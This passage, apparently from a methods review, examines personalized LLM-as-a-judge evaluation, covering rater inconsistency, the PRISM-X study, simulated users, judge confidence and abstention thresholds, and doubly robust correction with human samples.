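The researchers inferred these causes from the content and the scores, since nobody asked the participants. The 44 cases also don't show how common each cause is among ordinary ratings, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The distinction still matters for a personalized judge, which can't predict a non-attitude even in principle but might predict a constructed preference if it were given the consideration the person had in mind.

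A person's ratings can change without changing which of two answers they prefer. Someone who rates A at 80 and B at 40 today, and would rate both 15 points lower tomorrow, prefers A on both days. The PRISM figures therefore can't be put into the formula for the ceiling, though they suggest that preferences between closely rated answers are unstable.

Wording affects ratings too. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control system and 0 to a reworded version of it.

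The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in consistency, so a tester can't use them to pick consistent people in advance and has to ask some questions twice.

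People may not notice when a verdict presented as theirs is not the one they gave. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 participants picked the better of two AI answers. Four times per participant, the researchers presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Thirty-nine participants missed all four swaps. Some people who missed a swap justified the answer they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Methods such as PersonaJudge, which learn from explanations people give afterwards, may therefore learn from unreliable ones. The result is mildly reassuring for retests, because people who forget their choices this easily are unlikely to repeat them from memory.

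### PRISM-X: the same people, two years later

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from the original PRISM study for PRISM-X. The participants lived in 52 countries and had rated chatbots in late 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether an assistant trained on those ratings would suit the participants. They could also compare each participant with a simulated version of that person.

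Each participant tried four assistants without knowing which was which:

- **Generic:** Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged.
- **Pooled:** the same model, fine-tuned on all the PRISM preferences together.
- **Individual:** the same model, fine-tuned on PRISM with a short list of learned numbers for each participant, which goes in front of that person's prompts.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model of 8 or 70 billion parameters with a description of the participant in its instructions. The description contained either demographics alone or demographics plus a summary of their preferences by GPT-4o.

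Of the four rounds, one was on any topic, one on the participant's values, one on a controversial matter and one on emotional wellbeing. In each, the participant typed an opening message and picked a favorite from the four assistants' replies. They then talked with all four assistants for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the assistants' positions on the screen.

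| Assistant | Favorite first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Describing the participant in the instructions made the assistant less popular than the generic one, largely because its replies were shorter. Fine-tuning on people's preferences helped, but most of the benefit came from the pooled data. Individual training raised ratings by only 1.5 points, though the gain was statistically significant. After the full conversation, people did not rank either fine-tuned assistant first significantly more often than the other.

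The fine-tuned assistants also wrote longer replies, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favorite first reply by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual assistant still beat the generic one, while the pooled assistant lost more of its advantage. Individual training seems to have captured a little more than a liking for long answers. The gain is small, like the margins of the personalized reward models, but it was measured with real users.

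### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's demographics, description of their values and instructions for how an AI should behave. In one condition, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it received only the topic, held its own conversations with the four assistants, and then ranked them.

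The researchers compared the rankings on 1,855 rounds from 497 participants. They measured how often GPT-4o picked the person's favorite, and they used Kendall's τ to compare the full rankings. Four assistants make six pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D)/6.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. The last column gives the share of pairs in the right order, which is (1 + τ)/2 if there are no ties.

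| Whose ranking | Picked the person's favorite | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 79% |

Even when given the real conversations, GPT-4o got only about a third of the way from chance to self-consistency. Some of that improvement may not come from knowing the person, because participants decided how many messages to send each assistant, and the transcripts may therefore reveal which ones they enjoyed talking to. Kirk and colleagues' main comparisons are with chance and self-consistency, so they don't show how well GPT-4o would have done without the profile.

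To measure self-consistency, Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave in the same round, minutes apart. This is not a retest, so the figure misses any change of mind over days. It also includes disagreement between the two ways of asking. Across all their measures, including how much participants would pay for each assistant, about 65% of the comparisons between methods agreed on the best assistant in a given round.

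They also use this figure as a ceiling, but it is probably too low. If ratings and rankings are equally noisy measures of the same settled preference, the best possible τ is √0.57, or about 0.75, by the earlier derivation. GPT-4o's 0.22 would then be even further below what a perfect judge could reach.

### Right about the assistants, wrong about the people

Kirk and colleagues also used the Plackett-Luce model to estimate each assistant's overall strength from the rankings. The model gives each assistant a positive number, its worth, and an assistant's chance of ranking first is its share of the total worth. The model then fills second place in the same way from the remaining three. The worths from GPT-4o's rankings of the real conversations correlated at 0.99 with those from people's rankings. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, the correlation was 0.98.

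Such a correlation is compatible with poor individual predictions. Imagine a judge that ignores the person and draws its favorite by lottery, using the real shares of favorite first replies as the odds. Over thousands of rounds, its totals would match people's almost exactly. But its chance of matching the person in any one round is

0.318² + 0.285² + 0.220² + 0.177² ≈ 0.26,

which is hardly better than guessing. A judge that always picks the individual assistant would do better on people, at 31.8%, and its totals would be useless because they give the other three assistants nothing.

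GPT-4o's position bias shows how a judge's errors can cancel in the totals. When it read the real conversations, it ranked the assistant listed first as best in 33.8% of rounds and the one listed last in 15.0%. After its own conversations, it did so in 44.9% and 7.2%. People chose each position close to the expected 25% of the time, with a slight preference for the last. Because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, each assistant was listed first equally often, so the totals still reflected which assistants people liked. In any single round, however, the bias could make GPT-4o rank the wrong assistant first. If the order had been fixed, the totals would have been wrong too.

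GPT-4o's rankings also reflected people's average tastes. An answer's length, specificity and flattery of the user had about the same effect on its rankings as on people's. Matching these average tastes is enough to rank assistants.

The correlation obscures an important error: GPT-4o, reading the real conversations, ranked the pooled assistant above the individual one, the reverse of the order people gave. The real gap was small, so a slight error was enough to change the ranking. But that gap is the benefit of training on individuals, so a developer who used this simulation to find out whether personalization was worth the trouble would have concluded that it wasn't.

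When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it got the order right, although it was worse at predicting individuals. It also behaved unlike the people it was simulating. It favored standard policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. On a scale from 1 to 10, its messages scored 3.41 for flattery and agreement, compared with 1.18 for people's messages, and 2.27 for naturalness, compared with 7.28. The assistants also flattered it more and expressed stronger opinions than they did with real people. In real conversations, flattery from one side led to more from the other, but when the simulated user became more flattering, the assistant became less so.

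GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues call their prompting of it relatively naive. A newer model with a fuller description might do better, but GPT-5.2 scored 58.1% on people's strong preferences, so a newer model alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Simulating people from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough attempt to give a model a fuller description of a person, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the paper's current version, the simulations run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed surveys, a personality test and games played for real money, and repeated them two weeks later.

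Claude predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Park and colleagues withheld the answers it had to predict. They also dropped from the test any question that overlapped substantively with the interview or another survey question.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
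| Claude with a short persona the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with both, fine-tuned on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Even with a 2026 model, predictions from demographics were about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Interviews and surveys helped much more. Given only demographics, Claude matched the person's answers 61% of the time and those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time. Given both an interview and a survey, it matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed simulation 64%.

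*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites an earlier headline result that interview-based simulations reached 85% of people's own consistency. Dividing accuracy by consistency makes any method look good. Always predicting the most common answer scores 75% (59.3/79.5) without using any knowledge of the individual. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and the person's own consistency a method closes. Demographics close 5% of that gap, and the interview and survey together close about two-thirds.

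Park and colleagues also corrected for noise directly. On questions with ordered options, Claude's answers correlated with people's at 0.64. Dividing by the square root of the product of the people's reliability and the model's raised this to 0.74. A simulation that reproduced everyone's settled views would score about 1 after this correction, so people's inconsistency explains only a small part of Claude's errors.

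The gains may depend on how much the interview covers the later questions. The interview stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Differences in coverage may help explain why *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, which tested predictions further from the data in its personas, found almost no gain from rich data. Length mattered less, as Claude's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the interview.

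Rich descriptions didn't help with the money games, where participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 when it was given demographics and 0.29 when it was given the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. What people say about themselves may not reveal how they act when something is at stake. Picking the better of two chatbot answers is somewhere between stating an opinion and making a choice with something at stake, so it is unclear whether rich descriptions would help personalized judges.

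### Accurate about individuals, distorted as a group

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that predictions can match a population's summary figures without matching individuals, as happened in PRISM-X. Park and colleagues found that the reverse can also happen. Claude predicted individuals most accurately when given both interview and survey, but its answers varied only 87% as much as people's real answers. With demographics alone, they varied 70% as much.

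A judge that always gives its best guess tends to have this effect. For example, a user-blind judge that always picks the more popular answer gets as many people right as any user-blind judge can, but it predicts no disagreement. The same happens with the rule that always predicts a person's most frequent label, which PersonaJudge did not clearly beat.

The simulations also exaggerated experimental effects. In five published experiments that the participants repeated, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large when Claude had demographics and 4.9 times too large when it had the interview and survey. Someone who used such a simulation to plan a comparison of two assistants would overestimate the difference between them and recruit too few users to detect the real one.

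## When the judge should abstain

The judges described so far had to give a verdict on every case. A judge can instead abstain on cases where it is likely to be wrong, which makes its remaining verdicts more reliable. When Dong and colleagues kept only the verdicts GPT-4 was most certain of, its agreement with PRISM users rose from 73% to 90%, but those verdicts covered only 12% of the cases.

Whether a judge should abstain depends on why the case is hard. Sometimes it is hard because the person is indifferent. If someone finds two lentil recipes equally good, the correct verdict is "neutral," and a judge that abstains fails to report this. The two-round method of He and colleagues suits this case because it predicts whether the person has a preference before predicting which answer they prefer.

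When the judge has too little information about a person to predict their preference, it makes sense to abstain or look for more. For example, someone may strongly prefer one recipe because of an allergy, while their profile lists only age and country.

The judge can also be confident and wrong. For example, it may confidently pick a meatless recipe because the profile says the person is vegetarian, when the person is cooking for a friend who eats meat. A judge that abstains only when it is uncertain would not abstain here. The mistake shows up only when the verdict is compared with the person's actual choice.

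### Asking the judge how certain it is

Dong and colleagues asked the judge for a certainty score along with its verdict. Their prompt defined scores from 1 to 20 as little or no evidence in the profile, and scores from 81 to 100 as "direct and explicit evidence." They set a threshold by hand and called scores above 80 high certainty. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Judge | High-certainty share, PRISM | Right when certain | Right otherwise | High-certainty share, OpinionQA | Right when certain | Right otherwise |
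|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12% | 90% | 70% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Command R+ | 15% | 89% | 69% | 0.1% | 2 of 2 | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 75% | 63% | 45% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 67% | 59% | 97% | 57% | 57% |

GPT-4 was right on 90% of its 120 high-certainty PRISM cases and about 70% of the other 871. On OpinionQA, it was right on about 80% of its 480 high-certainty cases and about 60% of the other 2,535. GPT-3.5 was highly certain in nearly every OpinionQA case and no more accurate in those cases than in the rest, so its certainty was no help in deciding when to abstain.

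The table gives less clear support for Dong and colleagues' view that Llama 3 is also much worse than GPT-4 at estimating its own certainty. Llama 3 gave high certainty scores to far more cases, so its high-certainty group naturally contains more hard ones. A fair comparison would set a separate threshold for each model so that all answered the same share of cases.

GPT-4's 90% on PRISM may also be explained by easy cases. When GPT-4 knew only the person's religion, it still gave 92 cases a high score and was right on 81 of them (88%), though religion is rarely direct and explicit evidence about which chatbot answer someone prefers. Its score seems to have reflected how obvious the better answer was, and a user-blind judge might do just as well on obvious pairs. Dong and colleagues don't report how the user-blind judge did on those cases, so the 90% can't be credited to knowledge of the users.

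On OpinionQA, where neither option is better written, GPT-4's certainty scores worked more as intended, falling when it had less information about the person. It was highly certain of 480 cases with the full profile, 239 with three facts and only 10 with religion alone. On Empathetic Conversations, where the essays are nearly indistinguishable, it was highly certain of only 4 of 506 cases.

The crowd workers who guessed from the same OpinionQA profiles also stated their certainty. When they were highly certain, their majority vote was right in 30 of 42 cases (71%). GPT-4 was right in 38 of its own 48 high-certainty cases (79%), and Dong and colleagues conclude that it surpasses people on such cases. But the eight-point gap has a standard error of about nine points, so the result is compatible with no difference. GPT-4 and the workers were also highly certain about different sets of cases,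 and GPT-4's may have been easier.

### Calibration

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) calls a certainty score calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. For example, about 80% of verdicts with a score of 80 should be correct.

The scores in Dong and colleagues' test are not calibrated in this sense, and the prompt didn't really ask for calibrated scores. It describes a score of 50 as "clear and convincing evidence," although a 50% chance of being right on a two-way choice is no better than guessing. The same score also corresponds to different accuracy on different tasks. GPT-4's verdicts outside the high-certainty group were right 60% of the time on OpinionQA and 95% of the time on Personal Reddit. Applying the threshold to Personal Reddit would discard more than half of GPT-4's verdicts without improving accuracy.

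More often, judges are overconfident. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), an uncalibrated model kept 87% of the items at a confidence threshold of 0.9, but was right on only 77.7% of those it kept. The usual fix is to collect some human labels, fit a curve that maps raw scores to observed accuracy, and use the corrected scores.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for abstaining. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score gives no reason to answer one case and skip another. The score must also tend to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

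*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested whether a judge's stated confidence predicts when its verdict is correct. The judges, three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B, had no information about the user. When they stated their confidence as a number, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 on all three benchmarks. Chance is 0.50, so the stated numbers were useless for deciding when to abstain. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found an AUROC of 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo.

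The counts from Dong and colleagues give a similar figure. With each certainty score treated only as high or low, GPT-4's AUROC is about 0.55 on PRISM and 0.56 on OpinionQA. Llama 3's is 0.56 and 0.57, which supports the suspicion that its certainty scores were no worse than GPT-4's. The signal is weak, though the full range of scores might separate correct verdicts from wrong ones somewhat better than this two-way split.

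### Better signals than a stated number

A judge's internal probabilities are more informative. A language model assigns a probability to "A" and to "B" before it writes one of them. Badshah and colleagues recorded these probabilities with the answers in both orders and averaged them. Suppose the judge gives answer X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so the judge is nearly undecided, although it looked very confident in the first order. Averaging catches a common cause of confident errors, a bias toward whichever answer comes first. With this method, the AUROC rose to between 0.69 and 0.82. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

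Jung and colleagues imitate a panel of annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five example verdicts from a different real annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. With GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chat assistants, this method had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for ordinary probabilities.

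Most of that gain did not come from simulating particular people, though. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' verdicts with random ones, the AUROC was still 0.71. A panel is also the wrong measure for a personalized judge, because it estimates whether people in general would agree, not whether the judge can predict this person, who may have a very predictable minority taste.

In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona changes how confident a judge is. They told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to act as someone very high or very low on one of the Big Five traits. Each model rated a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, then stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Larger models tended to be overconfident. A persona low in conscientiousness reduced overconfidence in all 24 combinations of model,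 prompt and dataset.

The summary measure makes the easygoing persona look better than it is. The measure is the harmonic mean of the average confidence on right verdicts and 1 minus the average confidence on wrong ones. A judge that is 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong scores 0.33. A judge that is always 50% confident scores 0.50, although its confidence carries no information. The easygoing persona may therefore score well simply by lowering the judge's confidence on every verdict.

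A second experiment gives better evidence that the confidence scores are useful. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the ratings and confidence scores from all the personas. With GPT-4o-mini and no step-by-step reasoning, the classifier's agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance) was 0.364, and it fell to 0.321 when they removed the confidence scores. But the labels came from assessors of search results, not from people with the personalities in the prompts, so the study can't show whether a judge is more confident when it correctly predicts the preferences of the person described.

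### What a wrong verdict costs

With a usable probability, the rule for abstaining is simple. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right verdict costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, which might be the trouble of asking the person instead. If the judge is right with probability p, a verdict costs 1 − p on average. Answering is worthwhile when 1 − p ≤ c, so the judge should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − c.

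If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the judge should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If abstaining is more than half as bad as an error, the judge should never abstain on a two-way choice, because even a random guess is right half the time.

On PRISM, 90% of GPT-4's 120 high-certainty verdicts were right, compared with 70% of the other 871. If the judge answers all 991 cases, it makes 271 errors, 12 of them in high-certainty verdicts. If it answers only when its certainty is high, it makes 12 errors and abstains on 871 cases.

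| Cost of abstaining (c) | Answer everything | Answer only the 120 | Abstain on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 271 | 56 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 271 | 186 | 198 |
| 0.3 | 271 | 273 | 297 |

Abstaining on the 871 uncertain cases gives a much lower penalty than answering them at c = 0.2, but a slightly higher one at c = 0.3. The threshold of 80 is the best of these three policies only when c is between 0.10 and about 0.30.

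Even when the penalty for each abstention is 0.2, most of the reduction in total penalty comes from abstaining and very little from GPT-4's judgment. Abstaining on every case gives a total penalty of 198, only 12 more than using GPT-4's most certain verdicts. On OpinionQA, with the same penalty per abstention, answering the 480 high-certainty cases and abstaining on the rest gives a total of 602, while abstaining on all 3,015 gives 603, so GPT-4 contributes almost nothing. Reporting only the accuracy on high-certainty cases hides this because it omits how few of them there are.

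### Choosing the threshold from real verdicts

A threshold of 80, or any other number set by hand, is not guaranteed to produce the accuracy a tester wants. On summaries of Reddit posts, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement by accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9. GPT-4 Turbo reached the target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

The alternative is to choose the threshold on cases where people's verdicts are known. The rule in *SCOPE* is short enough to apply by hand. If a threshold accepts n verdicts, w of them are wrong, and the tester wants an error rate of at most α, the threshold passes if

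w ≤ αn − 1.

The method subtracts 1 from the number of errors allowed, in case the next, unseen verdict is wrong. It then uses the lowest certainty threshold that passes. On PRISM, 12 of GPT-4's 120 certain verdicts were wrong. A 10% limit allows only 0.1 × 120 − 1 = 11 errors, so the threshold of 80 just fails. On OpinionQA, a 20% limit allows 95 errors and GPT-4 made exactly 95, so the threshold just passes.

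Badshah and colleagues tested this on 2,000 pairs from each benchmark, using half to choose the threshold and half to test it. With an error limit of 10%, error rates stayed between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of pairs the judge could answer depended heavily on the limit. On MT-Bench, the general test of chat assistants, Llama 3.1 70B gave verdicts on 7% of pairs at a limit of 5%, 54% at 10%, 79% at 15%, and every pair at 25%.

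On Chatbot Arena, the same method covered between 43% and 58% of pairs at an error limit of 10%. The judges had no information about the users, and each label was the choice of the visitor who had asked the question. A user-blind judge can therefore agree with individuals 90% of the time if it abstains on the right pairs. For this reason, a personalized judge that abstains needs to be compared with a user-blind judge that abstains equally often. The result doesn't prove that GPT-4's profiles were useless on PRISM, because the datasets and signals differ.

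The guarantee has two limits for personalization. First, the cases used to choose the threshold must come from the same mix as later cases. Jung and colleagues showed that their version still holds when the assistants writing the answers change, but they did not test a change in the people. Second, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate over all accepted verdicts. If a judge is wrong on 45 of 900 verdicts for mainstream users and on 55 of 100 for everyone else, its overall error rate is 10%, but its error rate for the smaller group is 55%, which is worse than chance.

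### Who is missing from the remaining cases

Dong and colleagues advise testers to prioritize cases where the judge is highly certain, to make comparisons between personalization methods more meaningful. But skipping uncertain cases will tend to remove from the results people with unusual tastes, who are harder to predict, and people in groups that demographic profiles serve less well.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 users, 700 with common tastes and 300 with unusual tastes. In the first group, 60% prefer a new assistant to the old one, and in the second, 30% do, which makes 51% overall. The judge gives a verdict on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and every verdict is right. Among the 620 users it covers, 354 prefer the new assistant, so the developer sees 57% instead of 51%. A more accurate judge wouldn't fix this, because every verdict was already right.

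*Trust or Escalate* provides some evidence that abstention works this way. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of a set of Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, the majority made up 90.2% of the human verdicts on pairs the judge answered and 81.5% on pairs where it abstained. They count this as a success because the judge abstained on cases that people also find subjective. The gap is larger than it looks, because with so few annotators even random choices would produce a majority of about 70 to 75%.

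This finding is a problem for a personalized judge because knowing the person matters on the pairs that divide people. A judge that skips those pairs is left with ones on which almost everyone agrees, so it agrees with the person more often, but its information about that person becomes less useful.

Training has the same problem in a milder form. *Calibrating LLM Judges* suggests giving uncertain verdicts less weight. This keeps them in the data, but people who are hard to predict would still count for less.

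### Asking the person, or asking somebody else

The most direct solution is to ask the person whenever the judge abstains. This restores the missing users and shows whether they are indifferent. Each reply also adds to that person's preference history. But asking is a lot of work when the judge abstains often. At GPT-4's threshold on PRISM, a tester would have to ask about 88% of the cases. Asking is much more practical with a method that covers half the pairs.

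Sending uncertain cases to other people is easier to arrange, and papers on abstaining judges often suggest it. It works when a careful outsider can find the right answer, but it is a poor fit here because an outsider reads the same thin profile as the judge. On OpinionQA, crowd workers only matched GPT-4 overall. Dong and colleagues don't report how the workers did on the cases where GPT-4 was uncertain, so their results don't show whether handing those cases over helps.

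An uncertain judge can also look for more information before abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge of factual answers search the web when it is uncertain, then judge again with a second threshold. It abstains only if it is still uncertain. With Qwen3-14B on trivia questions and an error limit of 20%, the judge settled about 45% of cases without searching. The paper describes human review for cases where the judge abstains, but according to a footnote, the researchers excluded those cases instead.

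The equivalent for a personalized judge would be to search the person's history. But a preference may not be recorded anywhere, whereas a fact is usually on the web. In tests by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, retrieved choices barely helped judges on PRISM.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

If the tester only wants an average, such as how helpful users find an assistant, there is no need to abstain. The judge can rate every case, and a smaller sample of real ratings can correct its errors. The difficulty is that the people who give ratings may not resemble the users. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this with the estimate

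θ̂ = (1/Nₜ) Σ μ̂ᵢ + (1/Nₛ) Σ α̂ⱼ (Yⱼ − μ̂ⱼ).

The first sum runs over the Nₜ target cases, which represent the users the tester cares about. For each case, μ̂ is a model's prediction of the human rating, based on the judge's persona rating and facts about the rater and the text. The second sum runs over the Nₛ cases that the tester had real people rate. Y is the person's actual rating, so Y − μ̂ is the prediction's error.

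The weight α̂ corrects for who answered. It is 0 for people who gave no rating, and otherwise

α̂ = ω/π,

where ω is how much more common this kind of case is among the users than in the sample, and π is the chance that such a person finishes the task.

For the same 1,000 users, the model predicts that 60% of those with common tastes prefer the new assistant, which is right, and that 40% of those with unusual tastes do, which is ten points too high. Its average is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 54%. The tester then asks 100 people, 80 with common tastes and 20 with unusual ones. All 80 answer, but only 10 of the 20 do, and 3 of those 10 prefer the new assistant.

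People with unusual tastes make up 30% of users but only 20% of the sample, so ω is 1.5. Half of them answered, so π is 0.5 and each answer has a weight of 1.5/0.5 = 3. Their average error is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The other group's average error is zero, so the correction is 10 × 3 × (−0.10)/100 = −0.03. This lowers the estimate to 51%, which is the true figure.

The estimator is called doubly robust because accurate predictions can make up for wrong weights, and accurate weights can make up for wrong predictions. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the second sum removes any bias in the predictions, as it did here. If both are wrong, the estimate is off. For example, if the tester had given every answer a weight of 1, the correction would have been only one point and the estimate 53%. For the confidence intervals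 to be reliable in large samples, the product of the errors in the predictions and the weights has to shrink quickly enough, so both only need to be moderately accurate.

### How well the correction worked

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on fully synthetic data, on conversations from PRISM and on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings by people of different backgrounds. They varied how far the sample differed from the target users, how many raters dropped out and how good the persona ratings were. The table shows the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true average. This share should be about 0.95.

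| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES | Average error, PRISM (scale of 1 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 |
| Human sample alone | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.3 |
| Both, assuming a representative sample (RePPI) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Doubly robust | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

The doubly robust intervals were by far the most reliable, though their coverage on DICES was 86%, short of the intended 95%. Persona ratings alone had a larger average error than the skewed human sample alone on PRISM and on DICES (0.34 against 0.10), but a smaller error on the synthetic data (0.37 against 0.73).

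The PRISM column is weaker evidence about real users than its name suggests, because GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings and the researchers made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to them. The ten-point error of the persona ratings therefore reflects how the test was set up. DICES has real human ratings, and the researchers also tested persona ratings from actual models on it. These correlated weakly with people's ratings, at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, but the doubly robust intervals still beat the RePPI ones for every model.

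The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same text alike, whether or not they are in the sample. That fails if people who distrust chatbots skip the survey and would have given lower ratings, and nothing in the records identifies them. A tester can reduce the risk by choosing at random which cases people rate, including many that the judge was uncertain about. The tester then knows each case's exact chance of being picked and has to estimate only how likely people are to refuse. If nobody of a certain kind answers, there are no errors to weight, and the estimate for those people depends entirely on the judge.

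The correction also applies only to averages. In the example, it recovers the 51% without changing any prediction about an individual user, so it can determine which assistant to release but not which answer to show one person.
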